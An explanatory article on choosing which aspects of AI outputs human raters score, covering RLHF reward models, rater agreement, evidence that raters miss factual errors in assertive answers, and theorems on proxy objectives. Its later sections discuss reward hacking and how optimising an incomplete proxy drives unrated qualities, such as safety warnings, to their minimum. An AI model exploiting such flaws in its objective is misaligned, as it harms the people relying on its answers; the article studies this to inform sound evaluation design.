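# Choosing which aspects of AI outputs human raters should evaluate

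## What is decided when a rating task is designed?

Human raters examine the outputs of AI systems and record their judgements. Developers of chatbots, translation systems and summarisers depend on them because automatic measures capture qualities such as helpfulness or clarity poorly. A rater can give an *overall judgement*, which is either one score for a whole output or one choice between two outputs. A rater can also judge separate *aspects* of an output, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it addresses the question and whether its tone suits the reader. The task's designer has to choose between these before rating begins, and the choice limits what anyone can learn from the ratings.

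### Training and evaluation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings as a training signal. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Humans don't read most of the answers in this last step, so raters influence them only through the reward model.

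In evaluation, by contrast, a developer or an outside researcher averages raters' answers about a sample of outputs to estimate how good a system is, or which of two systems is better. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 research papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over those years. The share using a *model judge*, a language model that replaces the human rater, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a model judge against human ratings, and such a check itself needs a human rating task.

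Evaluation and training often use the same interface to collect ratings. On Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, visitors choose between two answers much as paid raters do when they produce training data. But a flaw in the ratings affects the two uses differently. If raters favour long answers too much, an evaluation will overrate the wordier system. In training, the reward model will also favour long answers, and optimising against it will make the system wordier.

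### Formats for the rater's answer

The simplest format is a yes/no label, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. A five-point scale gives finer grades. In Lambert's sample scale, a 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. A clear but wrong answer has no obvious score on this scale, because the scale combines several aspects into one number. The most common format in RLHF is a choice between two outputs. Some designs also let the rater say how much better the preferred output is, on a scale of five or eight steps; an even number of steps rules out a tie. Developers who collected these finer grades have often reduced them to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

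Raters who compare answers don't have to agree on what each score means, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. If every answer is compared with every other, four answers to one prompt need six comparisons, and ten need 45. Scoring each answer on its own takes only four or ten scores. For this reason, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters score answers individually when building the training set of rated chatbot answers described in *HelpSteer*.

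### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model has to output a number, while a comparison yields only a winner. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and identifies with the binary logit, a standard economic model of choice. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

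$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. The algorithm adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all pairs small.

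Scores of 12 and 11 would produce the same 0.73. A reward score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a high score does not mean the answer is good. Lambert points out that an answer can win a comparison without being correct, because it only has to beat the other answer.

The formula fitted to raters' choices has no term for any particular aspect of a response. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the score represents whatever aspects the rater was using. If people comparing medical answers favour the more reassuring one, the score partly measures reassurance, even if the developer didn't intend it to. A developer can narrow what the score measures by asking raters which answer is more accurate, instead of which is better, and fitting the same formula to those choices alone.

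### What an aspect is, and three kinds of it

An aspect is one quality of an output that a rater is asked to judge. Researchers also call it an attribute, dimension, facet or criterion, and they use the names of particular aspects loosely. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) describes three papers that all reported ratings of "fluency". One gave no definition, another defined it as being grammatical and well formed, and the third defined it as following the grammar and making logical sense, which are two separate aspects. An earlier survey of 165 papers found more than 200 such names, which it reduced to 71 that differed in substance.

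The wording of the question put to raters is part of the choice of aspect. To determine what an evaluation measured, Belz and colleagues give the question more weight than the name reported for the aspect. One team reported ratings of "naturalness" after asking whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence, which measures whether the sentence sounds native. Asking someone whether their bank account is overdrawn is native English, but it would be unnatural in the middle of cooking instructions, and a rater who sees only the sentence cannot know where it appeared.

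Aspects also differ in what a rater has to hold the output against. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form on which researchers document a rating experiment, separates three kinds on this basis. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, introduced the form, and Belz and Thomson (2024), in *HEDS 3.0*, revised it while keeping the division:

- **Quality of the output in itself.** The rater needs only the output. The Datasheet's example is how poetic a text is; for a medical answer, it could be whether the sentences are grammatical.
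- **Quality relative to the input.** The rater needs the prompt as well. Whether a medical answer deals with the question that the patient asked is an aspect of this kind.
- **Quality relative to something outside both.** The rater needs a source of facts, expert knowledge, or some other outside standard. Factual accuracy belongs here.

An answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug can be grammatical and entirely to the point. A rater without medical knowledge could mark it high on both counts in good faith, and only the comparison with something outside the conversation exposes it. The kind of aspect therefore has a bearing on who can judge it and how long the judging takes. (In their taxonomy Belz and colleagues separate out a fourth kind, in which the rater compares the output with target answers prepared in advance.)

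When scores will be added together, it also matters whether a higher score is always better. More accuracy is always better, but more length or technical depth may not be. Belz and Thomson use the term "features" for qualities like these, where the better end of the scale depends on the setting. HelpSteer's raters scored verbosity and complexity from 0 to 4, and a 4 on either scale describes the response without implying that it is good.

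### Rater agreement

Two people who judge the same output may give it different labels. Researchers measure *rater agreement* to see how far a result depends on who happened to do the rating. The obvious measure, the percentage of outputs with matching labels, can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In this invented example, two raters have each labelled the same 100 medical answers as correct or not correct:

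| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: not correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater A: correct** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Rater A: not correct** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. But each of them says "correct" 80% of the time, and two people doing that at random, without reading anything, would both say "correct" on 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not correct" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual coefficient for two raters, expresses how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

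$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the raters had agreed that 40 answers were correct and 40 were incorrect, and had disagreed on the other 20 equally in each direction, they would still have matched on 80%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Wrong answers are presumably what a medical team most wants to catch, but the table shows that the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them thought wrong.

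Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, but it also allows for missing ratings and can treat the gap between a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than the gap between a 1 and a 5. In the evaluation that accompanied HelpSteer, three volunteers ranked each set of answers by helpfulness, and Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383.

Labels can be wrong even when agreement between raters is high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Two raters with that weakness will agree with each other. Low agreement can come from careless work or a vague question, but also from reasonable people wanting different things from an answer.

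### The designer's decisions

Six choices shape most rating tasks: which aspects to ask about, how many aspects to include, at what level of detail to rate (the whole answer or each sentence in it), who judges, how many outputs they judge, and how many raters judge each output. Wang and colleagues made these choices twice in one project, once for training data and once for evaluating the resulting model, and the two designs were very different.

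| Decision | HelpSteer training data | HelpSteer human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects | Correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, plus overall helpfulness | Overall helpfulness only |
| Level of detail | Whole answer | Whole answer |
| Answer format | Score from 0 to 4 | Ranking of three answers |
| Raters | About 200 US-based contractors, who had taken a course and a test | 12 volunteers educated in computer science or a related field |
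| Outputs | 37,120 answers | Three answers to each of 80 prompts |
| Raters per output | At least two human reviews of each annotation | Three |

The training set needed 185,600 scores, five for each answer. The volunteers had much less to do. To limit fatigue, the researchers split the 80 prompts into four batches, and each volunteer ranked answers to 20 prompts. Neither design would have suited the other purpose. Twelve volunteers could not have rated tens of thousands of answers, and 80 prompts would have been far too few to train a reward model.

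Each of these choices uses rater time, which is expensive. Lambert describes a six-week contract for preference data at roughly half a million dollars as small. Rating more aspects takes longer per answer and may add less information than the number of aspects suggests, because a rater's general impression can influence every score (the halo effect). With more raters per answer, the same budget covers fewer answers. The designer also has to choose which outputs to rate. Belz and Thomson distinguish a simple random sample from a stratified one, which guarantees that each type of output is included. For rare but dangerous questions, this choice could determine whether raters see any at all.

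To illustrate these trade-offs, suppose a team has built an assistant that answers patients' health questions. The team has 100 rater-hours, or 6,000 minutes, to evaluate the answers. It mainly wants to measure how good they are, but would also like to use the ratings for training afterwards. Both doctors and laypeople are available, and for simplicity an hour counts the same whoever works it. The aspects that seem to matter are medical correctness, completeness, relevance to the patient's question, clarity and tone. A layperson can probably judge an answer's clarity in about a minute, but a doctor who has to check a dose against a guideline will need longer. To spend the least time on each answer, the team could ask one rater for a single overall score instead of a score for each aspect, and use the time saved to cover more answers.

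## What does a single overall judgement leave out?

An overall judgement leaves out the rater's reasons. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in model judges, seven people compared two responses. All seven thought response A was warmer and response B more direct, and six thought A more persuasive, but three chose A as better overall and four chose B. The raters agreed almost completely about warmth, directness and persuasiveness, and presumably differed over how much those qualities should count. A team with only the overall votes would miss this, and might blame careless raters or conclude that the responses were equally good.

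An overall score that barely drops when an answer contains a factual mistake would be worse for a team with a medical assistant. There is some evidence that this happens.

### Which errors lower an overall score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 product descriptions, news summaries and how-to answers. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each output contained each of ten types of error. A second group, who never saw the list of errors, scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The percentages below are averages over the four models and the reference texts.

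| Error type | What the rater looked for | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---:|
| Factuality | False statements, whatever the request said | 6.0% |
| Inconsistency | Information from the request misrepresented or changed | 5.7% |
| Relevance | Off-topic or irrelevant material | 5.2% |
| Repetition | Repeated items or phrases | 2.8% |
| Formatting | Format or length requirements ignored | 2.6% |
| Refusal | A reasonable request turned down | 1.9% |
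| Contradiction | Statements in the output that conflict with each other | 1.6% |
| Fluency | Bad grammar or spelling | 1.1% |
| Scope | Opinions, or offers to do things a chatbot can't do | 0.7% |
| Harmfulness | Unsafe or offensive content | 0.3% |

The researchers then predicted each output's overall score $y_i$ from its errors, where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if output $i$ contains error $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. They used Lasso regression, which in its usual form chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

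$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - w_0 - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|$$

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, so an error type keeps a weight only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Hosking and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. The size of a weight is how many points the predicted score drops when the error is present.

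Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller ones. The other four, which included harmfulness and poor fluency, had a weight of zero. The sample contained only about three harmful outputs, so this result doesn't show that raters don't mind harmful text. The penalty can reduce a weight to zero just because the error is rare. If an error occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, independently of the other errors, the penalty reduces its weight by $\alpha/(p(1-p))$ points, to a minimum of zero. For an error in 1% of outputs, the reduction is about one point, so the error could lower an output's score by a whole point on a five-point scale and still have a weight of zero.

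The same calculation makes the low weight for factuality harder to dismiss. The reduction is about half a point for refusals, which occur in 2% of outputs, but less than 0.2 points for factual errors, which occur in 6%. Refusal still had a much higher weight than factuality.

It is less clear why the weight is low. Raters may have noticed the false statements and cared little about them, or they may not have noticed them. Raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google when marking errors, but the instructions for overall scores didn't mention checking. The error marks may also have been unreliable, which would weaken their relationship with any score. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient of rater agreement, was 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factuality.

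### How well raters judged the errors

Hosking and colleagues tested the error marks in two ways. In the first, raters saw a normal output beside a *distractor*, which the same model had written for a different prompt. For example, a correct answer about removing a wine stain might appear under a question about growing tomatoes. The answer is irrelevant there but still true, and the instructions asked raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters scored the distractor below the normal output more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked distractors down for relevance and not for repetition or refusal, but they also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and let it influence their other marks (the halo effect).

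In the second test, the researchers examined whether confident wording hides errors. They told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing raters these instructions, and collected 1,500 new outputs. The instructions could have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the three researchers also labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves. They left refusals out of the main comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

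| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Even without any special instruction, crowdworkers reported factual errors only about a fifth as often as the researchers did, and less than a tenth as often for assertive outputs. The researchers found the fewest factual errors in the cautious outputs, where the crowdworkers found the most. Someone using the crowdworkers' error reports to choose between assertive and cautious outputs would have picked the less accurate style.

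The researchers' own rates are rough, because they had only about 60 examples for each of five conditions, including two that varied how complex the language was. They also concede that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. Even so, the gap of 22 percentage points between the two groups on assertive outputs is too large for sampling error to explain.

Asking raters about accuracy instead of asking for an overall score is not enough if they can't or don't check the facts, because their ratings will partly measure tone. Overall scores have a similar weakness. Across outputs, they had a correlation of 0.68 with rated assertiveness, although better answers may simply come across as more assertive.

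An appendix to the paper reports a *priming* effect, in which an earlier question changes the answers to a later one. The raters who marked errors gave an overall score afterwards, and in almost every case their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than did the scores of the group that had never seen the list. The order of the models also shifted slightly. Falcon 40B narrowly beat MPT 30B among raters without the list (3.79 to 3.76) but lost among those with it (3.66 to 3.77), and Falcon's outputs had more errors of most types. The differences are small, and the two groups were different people, but a team that wants to know how much each aspect matters to an overall judgement should collect the aspect ratings and overall scores from separate raters, or at least ask for the overall score first.

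### Evidence since 2023

The models in these experiments date from 2023, and current systems make different mistakes, so the exact weights won't carry over. Whether raters underweight accuracy also seems to depend on the task. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) examined choices between rationales, the explanations that models give for their answers, and found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which one people preferred. People comparing explanations may already be checking whether the reasoning is sound, which readers of a product description have little reason to do. However, the outputs in this study were no newer, since they came from systems including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1, so it doesn't show how raters judge today's models.

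Overall scores can also weigh factual errors very unevenly. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people gave scores from 0 to 100 to 64 items with errors about age, gender, colour or type. Gender errors lowered scores by about 28 points more than age errors did, and colour errors by about 20 points more, while type and age errors lowered them by about the same amount. An overall score reflects these differences without anyone having to set the weights, but a count that treats all errors as equal would miss them.

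### The case for overall judgements

Overall judgements are also quick. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of outputs overall and £0.60 for marking errors in a pair. They set the rates to give similar hourly pay, which suggests that marking errors took about twice as long. If an overall score for a medical answer took three minutes, raters could score 2,000 answers in 100 hours, or mark errors in 1,000 if that took twice as long. The real difference is probably larger, because the crowdworkers who marked errors missed most of the factual ones, and a doctor who looks up every dose will need more time than they took.

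The other advantage of an overall judgement is that raters can respond to qualities that nobody put on a list. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that use what they remember about a user. More personal answers might be welcome or intrusive, and a question about personalisation could have suggested to raters that more personal was better. The instructions therefore asked only which answer they would prefer to receive. Their choices were not very stable. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Raters were less consistent when they had first called a response "slightly better" rather than "much better", and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

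### Recovering aspects from overall choices

Overall choices may reflect qualities that no one listed, and these are easiest to identify afterwards when raters have also scored some aspects. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) used reviews from a machine-learning conference to estimate how reviewers turn scores for soundness, contribution and presentation into an overall rating. Most preference datasets, however, contain only the choices, and two responses usually differ in many ways at once. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The choice alone is consistent with either class size or alphabetical order being the reason, though people assume it was class size.

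One approach is to have a language model propose the explanations and then test them. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges outputs against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction, from choices to principles:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
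2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. For every pair, the principle favours the first response, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to predict the choices, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

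The top few principles form the constitution. To test it, a model judge uses it to predict choices that weren't used to produce it. Language models already know what people tend to like, so the judge can often predict these choices without the constitution's help. On AlpacaEval, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the human choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices on its own, and with 66% of a fresh set when given principles recovered from 65 reversed pairs.

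They also used the method to look for biases in about 13,000 choices from three datasets. On AlpacaEval, the principle of choosing the response with a numbered list applied to only 12% of pairs, but it predicted the choice in 73% of them. The principle of preferring neutrality over information predicted 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, but only 41% on Arena.

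Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the responses instead of the choices. They convert each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding in a pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active in any one pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard any description that doesn't match the feature reliably. Only now do the raters' choices come in. For each feature $z_j$, a regression estimates its effect on the probability that the rater chose the first response:

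$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\ell$ is the difference in length, included so that a preference for long answers isn't mistaken for a preference for something else.

The two stages separate what a dataset can measure from what its raters preferred. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the raters' choices can't show whether they would have liked a religious one. A team can check whether the responses differ in this way before paying for any ratings.

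Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The features predicted choices with an average accuracy of 0.67, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. Preferences differed sharply between datasets. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were toxic. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

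Some of the features would probably not appear on anyone's list. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Judging by the examples, raters seem to have disliked irrelevant advice, which in this dataset was often about sustainability. One user who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got advice on renting clothes to help the environment. Hostility to the cause is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. Anyone who plans to act on a recovered aspect needs to check it against examples in this way first.

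Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from the older method. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe responses on Arena but tended to find broader principles. Each method found some things that the other did not.

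### What recovery cannot show

Both methods find correlations. Findeis and colleagues point out that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well, and that none of them proves what a rater was thinking. Working out a rater's reasons is especially hard with chatbot responses because they vary in so many ways. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name 15 dimensions on which such responses differ, and these covered only 6% of the variation between the responses' embeddings, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines.

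Asking raters to explain their choices helps only to some extent. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But people can be wrong about their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice that their preferences had been swapped. Wojtowicz and colleagues let people confirm or remove the reasons that a model inferred from their choices. This improved predictions of later choices by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas but not for films, though people still preferred the edited account of their taste in films.

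Raters may not always have a reason for their overall judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, which is partly why Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. For example, two medical answers that differ only in the dose, 10 mg in one and 100 mg in the other, would have nearly identical embeddings.

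Better embeddings would not solve the problem if raters never noticed the wrong dose. They would choose the dangerous answer about half the time, and any method that works from their choices would estimate that the dose had no effect, just as it would if they had noticed the dose and not cared. If wrong doses tended to appear in more confident answers, the method could even estimate that raters preferred wrong doses. Hosking and colleagues had labelled the errors themselves, which is the only reason they could tell that crowdworkers were missing them.

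## What happens to qualities that nobody rates?

If the ratings used for training don't reflect a quality, such as whether a dose is safe, the assistant may lose that quality while improving at everything the raters score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) built a mathematical model to work out when this must happen.

### A model of an incomplete objective

In the model, people value $L$ qualities of the world. A state $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$ lists how much of each quality there is, and its true value $U(s)$ rises whenever one quality increases and the others stay the same. An AI system pursues a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for true value. The proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the qualities and rises with each of them.

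Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where the cost function $C(s)$ rises with every quality. Each quality $i$ has a minimum, $b_i$. The system moves through possible states until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps increasing the proxy if it has no maximum.

For a chatbot, the limited resource might be the length of an answer or the reader's patience. The $L$ qualities are everything people want from an answer, and the $J$ qualities are the ones that affect the ratings. Putting a quality on the questionnaire doesn't guarantee that it affects the ratings. The crowdworkers described in the previous section were asked to look for factual errors and still missed most of them.

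Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 says that if the system settles in some final state $s^*$, every quality missing from the proxy is at its minimum there:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every quality } k \text{ that the proxy omits}$$

To prove this, suppose the system reached its final state with an omitted quality still above its minimum. Reducing that quality slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. The system could use those resources to improve a quality that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not yet at its maximum, so the state was not final.

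The theorem doesn't imply that people end up worse off. If the omitted quality matters little, they may gain more from the other improvements than they lose.

### A worked example

Suppose the medical assistant's answers have room for ten sentences. Of these, $x$ address the patient's question and $y$ give warnings, such as which symptoms need a doctor. Raters score only how fully the answer addresses the question, so the proxy is $x$. The true value of an answer is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so a first warning adds more than a ninth. The assistant starts out overcautious, with one sentence addressing the question and nine giving warnings.

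| Sentences on the question ($x$, rated) | Warnings ($y$, unrated) | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Training raises both the ratings and the true value of the answers until $x = 5$. After that, true value falls while the ratings keep rising. Losing the last warning lowers true value by 0.84, nearly twice the total earlier gain of 0.47. A team that checked the answers at $x = 5$ would find that ratings and true value had risen together, and might reasonably conclude that the ratings were a good guide.

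The loss is bounded, however. An answer can't contain fewer than no warnings, so its value can't fall below 3.16.

### When people end up worse off

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a condition, Actual Balance, that guarantees a final state worse than the starting one. It requires that some omitted quality starts above its minimum and that every possible state with that quality at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The guarantee follows because, by Theorem 1, optimization pushes that quality to its minimum.

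The ten-sentence example meets this condition because the starting answer was worth 4 and the best possible answer without warnings is worth 3.16. If the assistant had started with very short answers, each with one sentence on the question and one warning, they would have been worth 2. The same training would then have left the answers better overall, even though it removed the warning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 is about unlimited losses. It says that true value will eventually fall below any level $u$, however low, if two conditions hold:

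- **Going too far in any direction is impossible or bad.** Take all the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, ignoring the minimums, and keep those worth at least $u$. For every $u$, this set has to be *compact*, which here means that it is bounded and includes its edges.
- **An omitted quality can fall far enough.** The level it has to reach depends on $u$.

The theorem also runs the other way: without compactness, the guarantee can't hold for every incomplete proxy.

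Diminishing returns help to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a quality as the true value of slightly more of it, divided by the cost:

$$\text{sensitivity of quality } i = \frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The set is compact if three conditions hold. First, value and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each quality. Second, the marginal cost of each quality stays above some fixed positive amount. Third, as the amount of a quality increases, its sensitivity approaches zero without ever rising.

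In an example from Neth, the loss depends heavily on how low the unrated quality can fall. True value is $x + y$, resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$. If neither quality can go below zero, the system ends at about $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a true value of 4.25. That is a loss for people who started at $x = y = 3$, with a value of 6, but a small gain for those who started at $x = y = 2$. If $y$ can fall as low as −10, the system ends at about $x = 4.32$, and true value is −5.68. With lower minimums, the loss grows without limit. An answer can do worse than leave out a warning, for instance by telling a patient to ignore chest pain, even though the number of warnings can't be negative.

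Neth has two objections to Theorem 2 as an explanation of real failures. The theorem predicts harm only if the minimum is low enough, which it may not be. Its first condition also rules out any measure of value that has a floor, although people can end up worse off even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Actual Balance avoids both problems. A team can also use it to check each quality it plans not to rate, by asking whether improvements elsewhere could make up for losing that quality completely. They probably could for polite greetings, but not for safe doses.

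### How far the assumptions hold

Theorem 1 depends on competition for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. All four draw on users' limited attention. True value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no amount can go below zero, optimizing a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement would result in about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

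Not all qualities compete like this. Correct spelling doesn't use up anything that an accurate dose needs, so rating only spelling creates no pressure to make doses less accurate. Other qualities conflict even when there is plenty of space, because an answer can't both agree with a mistaken patient and correct them. Qualities that usually rise together are harder to assess. Clear answers may also tend to be accurate in the data a team has collected, but Neth warns that such correlations can disappear under optimisation.

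Both theorems also assume strong optimisation. They describe where a system ends up but not how quickly it gets there. In the ten-sentence example, stopping anywhere before $x = 9$ would leave patients better off than at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. It shows that a very capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed objective tends towards catastrophe under certain conditions, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

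They also point out that most documented cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective, were harmless, and that changing the objective usually fixed the problem. This is a reason not to assume the theorems predict how every chatbot will behave, though the collections of cases they cite date from 2015 to 2019, when systems were much weaker. Neth cites more recent evidence in the other direction. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained systems against a simplified reward model and found curves that rise and then fall, as in the ten-sentence example.

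### Revising what raters score

The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to have a person look at the current state at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. A new proxy should include the qualities with the highest sensitivity at that moment.

In the ten-sentence example, the sensitivity of $x$ is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ and that of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. At the start, raters should score sentences on the question, because their sensitivity is 0.5 and that of warnings is 0.17. At $x = 5$ the two sensitivities are equal, and the team should stop. If training has already gone further, raters should switch to scoring warnings.

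Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions improve true value as long as the most sensitive qualities aren't all tied, but only if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. A wasteful system could destroy a large amount of an omitted quality for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately.

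A second remedy is to hold all omitted qualities at their current levels, so that the system can't improve the proxy by making them worse. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to protect a large and unknown set of qualities.

Neth objects that people can choose the most sensitive qualities only if they can measure every quality and its effect on true value. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. This is a serious problem for the proof, but less so for a practical version of the remedy. A doctor may not have time to look for missing warnings in tens of thousands of training answers, but could check 100 answers after each round of training. If the number of warnings was falling, the team would find out long before they disappeared.

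Neth's own suggestion is even less demanding. Developers would stop when things seem to be getting worse, then try to build a better proxy. They would need to know only whether true value was rising or falling, though he admits that even this can be hard to tell. Harm may appear late or have another cause. People also can't check for a quality that nobody has thought of, so teams need methods for finding missing aspects.

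### When the proxy includes everything

Having raters score every quality that matters isn't always enough to avoid the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this by studying proxies that rise with every quality people value but trade the qualities off against each other at the wrong rates.

Cross and colleagues prove a result about the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no quality can increase without another decreasing. They show that when the possible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind can reduce true value to $\eta$ or below if and only if at least one state on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less. The system will end up on the frontier, but possibly at its worst point.

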